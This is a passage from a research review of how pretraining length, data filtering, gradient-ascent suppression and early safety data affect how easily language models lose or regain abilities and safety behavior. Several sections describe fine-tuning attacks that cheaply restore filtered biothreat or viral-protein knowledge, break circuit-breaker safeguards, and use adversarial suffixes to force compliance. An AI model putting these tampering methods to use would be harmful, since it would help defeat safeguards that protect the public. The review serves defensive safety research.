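where $d$ is the width of the network. With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the term $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. A pattern of strength 2 can then lower the loss by 3, while one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Long pretraining adds ever weaker patterns, so at some point each new one does more harm than good.

Springer and colleagues proved a similar result for fine-tuning on a task that differs enough from pretraining. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays the decline, but the network then learns the new task less well.

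### Token count or learning rate

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect while disagreeing about its cause. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, whose team includes three of the original researchers, found rising sensitivity in models with 20 to 150 million weights. They approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

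where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $\Delta$ is the change in the weights, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that change. High curvature, or sharpness, means that a small movement does a lot of damage. In their experiments, $\kappa$ rose steadily with the number of pretraining tokens.

Rofin and colleagues think the main cause is that the learning rate is lowered toward the end of pretraining. At a learning rate $\eta$, training tends to become unstable where the curvature exceeds about $2/\eta$. Lowering the rate raises this limit, which lets the network settle where the curvature is higher, or "sharper". SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, is a useful case because its developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Its estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Forgetting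 during later fine-tuning jumped at the same time. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that the lower rate caused the forgetting.

Pretraining without the final reduction in learning rate seems to help even in very long runs. Yano and colleagues pretrained models with a billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. The model trained at a constant learning rate scored 1.5 points below the best model with a falling rate before fine-tuning, and 0.7 points above it afterward. In runs with less data, models of this size trained with falling rates were two to three times as sharp as those trained at a constant rate.

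The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small models, sensitivity grew with the number of tokens even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, which might give sharpness more time to build up. SmolLM3's long phase at a constant rate avoids this problem, and during that phase fine-tuning changed the model's internal features about as much at later checkpoints as at earlier ones. If that holds for other models, starting a correction from a checkpoint saved just before the learning rate falls could work better than starting from the finished model.

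It is also unclear how general the effect is. Springer and colleagues conjecture that progressive sensitivity is universal. But *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small disturbances alter the outcome of training, found that longer pretraining made language models less stable during fine-tuning but made small vision models more stable.

### Reducing the damage

Watts and colleagues reduced the damage by changing pretraining. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization, computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training toward flatter regions of the loss. In a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the results on code were equally good. Raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final period in which it is reduced also helped, even when these changes made the model worse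 before fine-tuning.

The method can also work late in training. Watts and colleagues applied it during 50 billion tokens of midtraining to OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Compared with ordinary midtraining, it reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on math and by 35 percent after instruction tuning, but it didn't help after fine-tuning on text about music.

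Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, changed the fine-tuning instead. They began with the pretraining objective and gradually replaced it with the new one:

$$J_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{pretraining}}+\alpha\,J_{\text{new}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first part of fine-tuning. With the usual abrupt switch, OLMo-1B got worse with more pretraining, as Springer and colleagues had found, but with the gradual switch its performance held steady or improved. On one of the two instruction data sets, the final checkpoint gave the best result, even though it was expected to be the most overtrained. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining data throughout fine-tuning also helped. The damage depends on how developers fine-tune the model as well as on how long they pretrained it. Both remedies need pretraining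 data or a good substitute, which people outside the company that trained the model may not have.

### What a more sensitive model means for removal

None of these experiments tried to remove an unwanted behavior, and Springer and colleagues mention unlearning only as a possible extension. The results do suggest how more pretraining could raise the removal cost $C(t)$. A model pretrained for longer can still be changed, but changing it does more damage to its other abilities, so a correction that works is more likely to cause more than the allowed loss $d$.

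Watts and colleagues' approximation can be used to estimate this effect roughly. If the loss may rise by at most $d$, the correction can move the weights a distance of at most $\sqrt{2d/\kappa}$. Doubling the sharpness shortens that distance by 29 percent, and tripling it by 42 percent. The real reduction may well be smaller, because the approximation usually overestimates the damage, especially in models trained on many tokens. Also, the two- to threefold difference that Yano and colleagues found is an average over all directions, while the effect on a correction depends on the curvature in the direction it moves the weights.

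A model pretrained for longer may lose more during fine-tuning and still be the better one to correct. Before the bottom of the U-shaped curve, it starts out better by enough to outweigh its extra losses. After that point, it's better to go back to an earlier checkpoint. For OLMo-1B, going back from 3 trillion tokens to 2.3 trillion would have produced a better model after instruction tuning. For OLMo-7B, the same step would probably have discarded useful training.

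### When models become slower to learn

A network can also become slower to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), a team at the AI company Zyphra tested for this in GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens. The team trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and recorded how quickly its prediction error fell.

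At first, practice with other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. Later, learning became slower again. This began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points:

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{\,0.8269}$$

$P$ is the number of weights, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models keep their plasticity for longer but start to lose it after fewer tokens per weight. The formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

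Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the results for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But OLMo-7B is 22 times as large as any model they trained. The agreement may also be partly a coincidence, because a model that learns Vietnamese slowly has a different problem from one that forgets science while learning to follow instructions. The causes may also differ. The Zyphra models trained at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up in each block, so a final reduction in the rate can't explain their decline. Abrupt changes of language can't fully explain it either, because three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together. The researchers checked for inactive units, growing weights, and overly narrow or diffuse attention, but none of these consistently tracked the decline.

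The changes were small, typically a percent or two in the overall measure of learning, and changing a behavior should take far less learning than acquiring a language. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, Pythia-6.9B learned a backdoor equally fast at three points in pretraining. But all three points were within the first 300 billion tokens, and the formula would predict a decline only much later for a model of that size, so the experiment couldn't have detected one.

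Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports a more drastic effect, but for particular capabilities. Dong trained small models on plain text for varying lengths of time before adding passages of repeated tokens that taught a new capability. The longer the wait, the longer the capability took to form, and after a long enough wait it never formed. The ordinary loss kept falling throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. Resetting only the query and key weights, which determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, made the capability learnable again in all six runs. Resetting the value weights, which determine what information those tokens pass on, didn't work in any of six. If this applies more widely, a late correction might fail when it requires a new mechanism, while one that reuses existing mechanisms would still work. Training a model to flatter less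 probably reuses existing mechanisms.

### Elasticity

An earlier study, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes long-pretrained models as hard to move away from what they learned in pretraining. It calls this elasticity, meaning that a pretrained model resists alignment training and tends to return toward its pretrained behavior after being aligned.

Their theory treats training as data compression. A model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits, because a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model with limited capacity will do best overall by giving priority to its largest data set. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data and $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data. Adding a small amount of other data makes the model compress both less well, at rates related by

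$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses each data set, $l$ is the amount of new data relative to $D_2$, and $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, alignment should degrade on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the two data sets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiff spring only a little and the weak one a lot.

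This result depends on an assumed statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The theory also treats the model as compressing all the data sets together, so the order of training makes no difference. It suggests that the effects of a small amount of alignment data will be easy to undo, but it can't show whether those effects would have lasted longer if the model had been trained on the same data earlier.

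To test resistance, they fine-tuned pretrained models on three equal parts of a data set and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and the reverse. Across three models and three data sets, training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when later copies learned from earlier copies' answers. Some gaps were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is fairly weak evidence for a pull toward pretraining, because loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier copies may simply have written more predictable text.

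The rebound experiment is more relevant to durability. Ji et al. trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The corrected models in He et al. did not rebound this way. They relearned misalignment more slowly than a model that had never been misaligned or corrected.

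Ji and colleagues then repeated the test on checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With more pretraining, the good behavior disappeared faster at first and more slowly later. They interpret the fast phase as the model returning toward its pretrained state, and the slow phase as resistance to further change once it is close to that state.

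Later work weakly supports the idea that further fine-tuning moves aligned models back toward their pretrained versions. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples at a time. They compared examples that produced large gradients, and therefore large changes to the weights, with examples that produced moderate ones. Llama-3.1-8B's predictions were closer to those of its pretrained version after training on the large-gradient examples (a divergence of 0.51, against 0.68 with moderate gradients). Attacks meant to get harmful answers succeeded 3.2 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 15.1 percent after training on large-gradient examples, and 4.9 percent after training on moderate-gradient ones.

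This fits elasticity, but the large gradients came mainly from tasks that required very short answers, while the aligned models tended to write long ones. Some of the apparent return to pretraining may therefore be a change of format. Bach and colleagues found only a modest tendency for the large gradients to point back toward the pretrained weights, and only in the last layer.

### Whether both accounts can be true

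Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model lose more of its pretrained abilities during fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues say that such a model resists changes to what it learned in pretraining, but they measured a different kind of loss.

| Study | Purpose of the fine-tuning | What the researchers measured | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Teach instructions and other tasks | Damage to pretrained abilities | More damage |
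| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | Teach Vietnamese | Speed of learning | Usually faster at first, eventually slower |
| Ji and colleagues | Reverse earlier alignment | Loss of the aligned behavior | Rapid early loss, then a slower decline |

Both accounts can hold because the elasticity formula gives only the ratio of alignment damage to pretraining damage. Suppose that pretraining grows from 2 to 3 trillion tokens and that the same fine-tuning then does 20 percent more damage to pretrained abilities. If the alignment data and the constant factor stay the same, the ratio should grow by 50 percent, so damage to alignment should grow by 80 percent. Springer and colleagues' results do conflict with a more literal reading of the spring comparison, in which more pretraining makes the pretrained side stiffer, so the same force moves it less.

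Progressive sensitivity might explain the TinyLlama result without any pull toward pretraining. If changes to the weights do more damage in a model that was pretrained for longer, they could disrupt recent alignment as easily as old knowledge. The learning rate may also have been falling between those checkpoints, which would have made the later ones more sensitive. Someone could test this by aligning checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate, fine-tuning them all on the same unrelated data, and measuring how much alignment and pretrained knowledge each one loses. Both losses should grow together if the models are becoming more fragile in general, while elasticity predicts that the loss of alignment should grow faster.

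The two explanations also have different implications for unwanted behaviors. Fragility would make any late correction more damaging, wherever the behavior came from. Under elasticity, a habit learned from a small fine-tuning set should fade easily, whereas one that is common in the pretraining data would tend to return after a small correction.

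## Keeping a capability out from the start, or suppressing it partway

If correcting a long-pretrained model damages it, and a little fine-tuning can reverse the correction, developers might do better to keep the model from learning an unwanted capability at all. The simplest way is to filter the pretraining data. For dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, filtering has worked better than most attempts to remove it after training, when tested by trying to teach the model that knowledge through further training. These tests matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

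### Filtering out text about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed documents on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents and 9 percent of the midtraining ones. A looser version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored many of them. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

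The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Models can often guess the answers from the options alone, so the researchers made two versions that are harder to guess. The first leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On it, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent and the strictly filtered one 35.4 percent. In the second, the model never sees the options side by side. The unfiltered model scored 36.3 percent and the strictly filtered one 24.4 percent, which is about what random guessing would give. The average score on general tests barely changed (56.1 against 55.5 percent).

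O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of scientific papers the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models that had safeguards added in post-training. One safeguard, circuit breaking, retrains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles the original activity. Another version also trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of that activity. Before any tampering, these safeguards worked about as well as filtering, but the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguarded ones. Circuit breaking quickly failed even when the models were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

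Wikipedia text can't have taught the circuit-broken models much about bioweapons, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about other safeguards, because two attacks got harmful answers from the protected models without fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to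 make.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the removed data are easy to get. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict protein sequences, leaving out proteins from viruses. Compared with unfiltered models, the filtered ones were worse at predicting viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79, well under 1 percent of the cost of pretraining it. Filtering is therefore a strong defense only if the removed data are hard to find or recreate.

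### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is wasteful, because a long article about hospital architecture may have only two sentences about infections. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. About 77 percent of the documents in their data contained at least one medical token, but even in the documents that their classifier labeled medical, only half the tokens were medical.

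They compared two ways of doing this, masking and removal. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original. Masking keeps sentences intact, but it may let the model learn something about medical words from their surroundings.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the effect as a slowdown:

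$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

$C_f$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, and $C_b$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown, $C_f/C_b$, was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. The slowdown grew with model size because unfiltered models improved at medicine much faster than filtered ones.

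The 7,000 figure is approximate, because it seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the models tested. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A model trained with 7,000 times less compute would therefore have about 22 million weights, fewer than any model in the comparison. But other tests also show a large loss of medical knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and when asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

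For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. One model had learned medicine normally and then gone through RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on medical text toward a random pattern. At 1.8 billion weights, relearning took 13 times as many tokens for the model trained with token removal as for the RMU model, 3 times as many for the one trained with masking, and 1.5 times as many for the one trained on filtered documents.

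Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model was the worst at predicting medical text, with a loss three times that of the token-removal model. Most of that gap disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

### Starting the filter late

A developer might prefer to filter only the later part of a pretraining corpus, since filtering all of it takes more effort. Rathi and Radford tested this in models of up to 521 million weights by varying when masking began. When it began 40 percent of the way through pretraining, the slowdown was about a tenth as large as with masking from the start. Filtering only near the end was even less effective.

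Filtering that starts partway through training limits what a model learns afterward, but it doesn't remove what the model already knows. If a model learned no more medicine after the first 40 percent of training and forgot none, it would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 40 percent of the compute, a slowdown of only 2.5 times. The actual slowdown could be larger, because the model may forget some medicine during the remaining 60 percent.

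This experiment doesn't show that medical knowledge learned early is especially hard to remove. Models whose filter started later had also trained on more medical text, so the delay and the amount of exposure changed together. Rathi and Radford measured only how well the models with delayed filters predicted text, and did not try to retrain them on medicine.

The paper concludes from the benefit of early filtering that a developer could easily restore dual-use knowledge to a filtered model for trusted users, while an attacker would still find it difficult to do so. The delay experiment only weakly supports this, because adding knowledge late differs from filtering it late.

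### Training against medical text during pretraining

Filtering only withholds examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained the model to do badly on medical text during pretraining. They too used medicine as a stand-in, and their models had 113 million to 1.03 billion weights.

They first removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20 percent of all tokens, and pretrained on the rest. They kept the most clearly medical quarter of the removed text for "suppression" steps. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one step that increased its prediction error on this text. Leaving aside the details of the optimizer, the step is

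$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $L_{\text{med}}$ is the loss on medical text, $\eta_t$ is the current learning rate, and $c$ sets the strength of the step. An ordinary training step has a minus sign, which lowers the loss. The strength was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest, and the extra steps added about 2 percent to the compute.

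This is gradient ascent, which often wrecks a finished model. Here, 50 steps of ordinary pretraining can repair the damage before the next suppression step. Each kind of step also needs its own running averages of past gradients, which the optimizer uses to set the size and direction of an update. When both kinds shared these averages in a 113-million-weight model, loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. Medical loss was also much higher, but nearly all of the excess disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

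To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi counted how many PubMed tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that loss in the fewest tokens.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
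| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, recovery took 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with document filtering alone. General loss was only 0.01 higher than in the unfiltered model, but loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone. RMU looks better here than in Rathi and Radford's test because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had already been trained without most of the medical text.

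Gradient ascent on a finished, filtered model with 521 million weights, using the same medical documents, increased the tokens needed for recovery by only about 5 percent, whereas suppression during pretraining multiplied them by 13.5. Few experiments come closer to comparing early and late versions of the same correction. But the late version also had no ordinary pretraining between its steps, only a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. The early version's advantage may come from alternating gradient ascent hundreds of times with ordinary pretraining that repairs the damage, in which case starting early may not be essential.

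### How much resistance this is

The absolute amounts of fine-tuning are tiny. Each step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest filtered model recovered the capability in two or three steps and the suppressed one in about 51. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, equal to 0.01 percent of its pretraining tokens. In contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning for thousands of steps.

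The choice of test probably explains much of this gap. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about biology, while Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model. A model can improve at this by learning how medical papers are written. The 521-million-weight model with document filtering recovered by this measure without getting any closer to the unfiltered model on medical questions. Its loss on the answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it when it counted as recovered.

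The suppressed model of the same size improved a lot on those questions, from 5.33 above the unfiltered model to 2.32 above it, but it was still further behind than the filtered model. The 20-fold figure therefore measures how much suppression slows adaptation to medical papers, not how much training it takes to restore medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also continued fine-tuning the largest models on 16 million tokens. On medical questions, the measure closer to actual misuse, the suppressed model still did worse than the one with document filtering, but it no longer did worse than the one with token filtering, the best filter.

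The trend with model size is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of tokens needed grew with size. The results differ partly because the shares are measured against different pretraining totals. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

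### When suppression begins

Glarou and Jaggi also started suppression at different points in pretraining. When they started later, they applied suppression steps more often to keep the total number the same. Runs that started at 20 percent of pretraining had one every 40 steps, and runs that started at 60 percent had one every 20. They adjusted the suppression strength so that general loss stayed about equal.

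| Model size | Suppression begins | Tokens to recover, relative to document filtering | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 3.05 times | 1.01 |
| 113 million | 20% | 3.01 times | 0.90 |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.67 times | 1.18 |
| 224 million | 0% | 4.07 times | 0.73 |
| 224 million | 20% | 6.11 times | 0.72 |
| 224 million | 60% | 6.78 times | 0.96 |
| 521 million | 0% | 13.53 times | 0.70 |
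| 521 million | 60% | 16.01 times | 1.02 |

Starting at 60 percent made recovery slowest at every model size, but it also did the most harm to biology. That harm grew with scale, with biology loss 0.17 higher than when starting at the beginning in the smallest model and 0.32 higher in the 521-million-weight model. The late start also did slightly more harm to general knowledge in the larger model (0.22 against 0.17), but slightly less in the smallest.

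Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early suppression becomes more attractive as models grow. In the model with 521 million weights, starting suppression immediately gave 85 percent as much resistance as starting late, and did less damage. But the figure was 83 percent in the smallest model and 60 percent in the middle one, so the three sizes don't establish a trend in resistance. They pretrained each model only once and did not test different start times in the model with 1.03 billion weights.

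The late start's more frequent suppression steps don't alone explain its advantage. In the smallest model, taking a suppression step every 20 training steps from the beginning gave only 2.77 times the resistance of filtering, against 3.67 for the late start. However, these steps had to be weaker to keep general loss the same, with a strength of 2.2 instead of 3.8. A late start may work better because the model can tolerate stronger steps in the last part of training.

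Starting a filter late makes it less effective because it leaves in place what the model has already learned. Suppression can act on that knowledge directly, so delaying it sometimes makes it more effective. These models also had less knowledge to undo, because the document filter had been running since the start.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest a further reason, but only as a hypothesis. Early in pretraining, a model may use the same features to predict medical text and much else, so raising the loss on medical text would disrupt those shared features. Later, medicine may have its own features, which suppression can damage more selectively. Larger models might reach this stage sooner, so suppression could start earlier in them.

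This would mean that entanglement decreases with training, the opposite of the usual worry. Wybitul and colleagues' results with steered models also suggested that early entanglement need not be permanent. But the biology results don't fit the hypothesis well. If medicine and biology separate as training continues, late suppression should spare biology, but it did more damage there at every size. Perhaps medicine separates from general text early but stays close to biology, or perhaps the stronger late steps caused the damage. The obvious next experiment is to measure the features at the different starting points, which nobody has done.

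*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) forces features to separate instead of waiting for them to do so, steering what the model learns about the unwanted subject into removable weights, much as Wybitul and colleagues did. When the experimenters removed biology learned from Wikipedia, this method balanced forgetting against keeping other knowledge better than filtering did. It also worked well when some text was mislabeled. Documents that a filter misses can affect weights throughout the model, but with this method, most of what the model learned from missed documents still ended up in the removable weights.

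### What filtering can't prevent

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Like the unfiltered model, their filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. An assistant that can search the web could find such text itself. Circuit breaking helped against this problem because it interferes with how the model processes dangerous biology, wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering protected the model better than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

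Training the filtered models on false biology didn't help much either. O'Brien and colleagues added papers rewritten with incorrect biology to midtraining, expecting them to make the real facts harder to learn. The papers seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. The team suspects that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

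Filtering may also fail for propensities. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Two earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to explain how to modify a virus, but no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Rathi and Radford, however, expect their results to extend to filtering for misalignment, though they tested only medical knowledge.

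## Safety data introduced early, midway or never

Filtering removes text about a dangerous subject, but O'Brien and colleagues doubted that it would prevent tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. A developer can instead rewrite harmful text so that the model learns about the subject and about good conduct together. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to start doing this. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, 20 or 60 percent of the way through, or never.

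### The safety data and the two ways of answering

The safety data took three forms. In the first, another language model rewrote harmful web pages, keeping useful facts but explaining why the behavior was dangerous. In the second, the most harmful pages became short conversations in which someone asks for help with something harmful and gets a refusal. The third was a warning tag, a special token scattered at random through harmful text so that the model would learn to predict it there. The researchers ran the experiment with all three forms and also without the tags.

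The models trained only on text rated as safe until the safety data began, and the "never" model did so throughout. A later start therefore didn't give a model more time to learn unwanted behavior from raw harmful text. The experiment compares schedules for preventing unwanted behavior but doesn't measure how hard it is to remove a behavior the model already has.

Sam and colleagues generated answers in two ways. In ordinary sampling, the model draws each next token from the ten most likely tokens. SafeBeam extends ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly drops the half in which the warning tag is most likely to come next. SafeBeam only works if the model has learned what the tag means.

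### Results at each stage

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on math | About 20% | 0% |
| Under adversarial prompts | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The researchers tested whether the base model would continue the beginning of a harmful text. After instruction tuning, which included some refusals, they tested the model on four standard collections of harmful requests. They then trained it for one pass on a set of school math problems. The point at which safety data was introduced made the clearest difference after this last step, so it seems to affect how well safe behavior lasts more than how the model behaves at first.

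A search algorithm created the adversarial prompts by adding a string of characters to each harmful request and adjusting the string over 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". SafeBeam did better with a delayed start only on this test, and I don't see an obvious reason why.

The error ranges for ordinary sampling come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't measure how much the results would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

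With ordinary sampling, the base model that never saw safety data was the least safe, possibly because a model that has seen little harmful content is worse at recognizing it. A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects, where the only forbidden statements named a drug as a way to cause a harmful effect. The researchers removed all of these from the training data but kept ordinary statements about side effects, which a model can reverse. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks on the filtered model succeeded 43 percent of the time. When the forbidden statements were rewritten as warnings instead of removed, the figure was 62 percent, so rewriting isn't always better than filtering. Adding short safety judgments throughout the filtered text lowered the success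 rate from 43 to 2 percent.

### What later papers say about the study

Other researchers cite the start-time experiment for a simpler result than the table shows. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) states that such interventions have more impact the earlier they begin. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that earlier interventions make models more robust.

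Sam and colleagues released their paper in January 2026 and revised it in February, so some of these citations may rest on the first version. In the revised abstract, they write that the best start time "is not one-size-fits-all" and recommend starting at 20 to 60 percent for ordinary sampling and at 0 percent for SafeBeam. Their revised conclusion isn't entirely consistent with this. They still describe better safety after harmless fine-tuning, with starts at 0 or 20 percent, as their clearest result, and only the 20 percent start fits both descriptions.

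### Abilities and internal features

Starting early did not make the models less capable:

| Safety data begins | Average of seven tests | Trivia | School math | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 42.9% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 43.5% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 42.9% |

The model that started on the rewritten pages earliest has a higher average score than the model that never saw them, but nearly all of that lead comes from the trivia test. Without it, their averages are 41.3 and 41.1 percent. The rewritten pages may have supplied extra facts, though the model that started on them 60 percent of the way through training did no better at trivia than the one that never saw them.

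With ordinary sampling, the models that saw safety data early were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused these requests slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a less favorable result for SafeLM, a public model pretrained with the same kinds of safety data from the start. After both models received identical post-training, SafeLM scored well below SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size, on tests of knowledge, common sense and math. The two models were released separately, so their safety data may not be the only difference.

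Sam and colleagues also examined their models with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Each probe was trained on 500 safe and 500 harmful web texts and then classified new ones. The probes worked better when safety data had begun earlier, slightly so without warning tags and much more so with them. A plausible reason is that a model has to detect harmful content to predict the tag, and an early start gives it more training in doing so. This would also explain why SafeBeam usually worked best with a start at 0 percent. But clearer internal separation didn't always mean safer behavior, since with ordinary sampling the models that started later were often safer.

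### Separating timing from quantity

The model that started at 0 percent trained on the mixture containing safety data for all 600 billion tokens. The model that started at 20 percent trained on it for 480 billion, and the one that started at 60 percent for 240 billion. A later start therefore also meant less safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that safety does not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, because with ordinary sampling the models trained on less of it were often safer than the one trained on the most.

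This rules out the idea that more safety data is always better. But an intermediate amount could still be best, regardless of timing. The reply also doesn't apply to the probes or most of the SafeBeam results, where the model with the most safety data did best.

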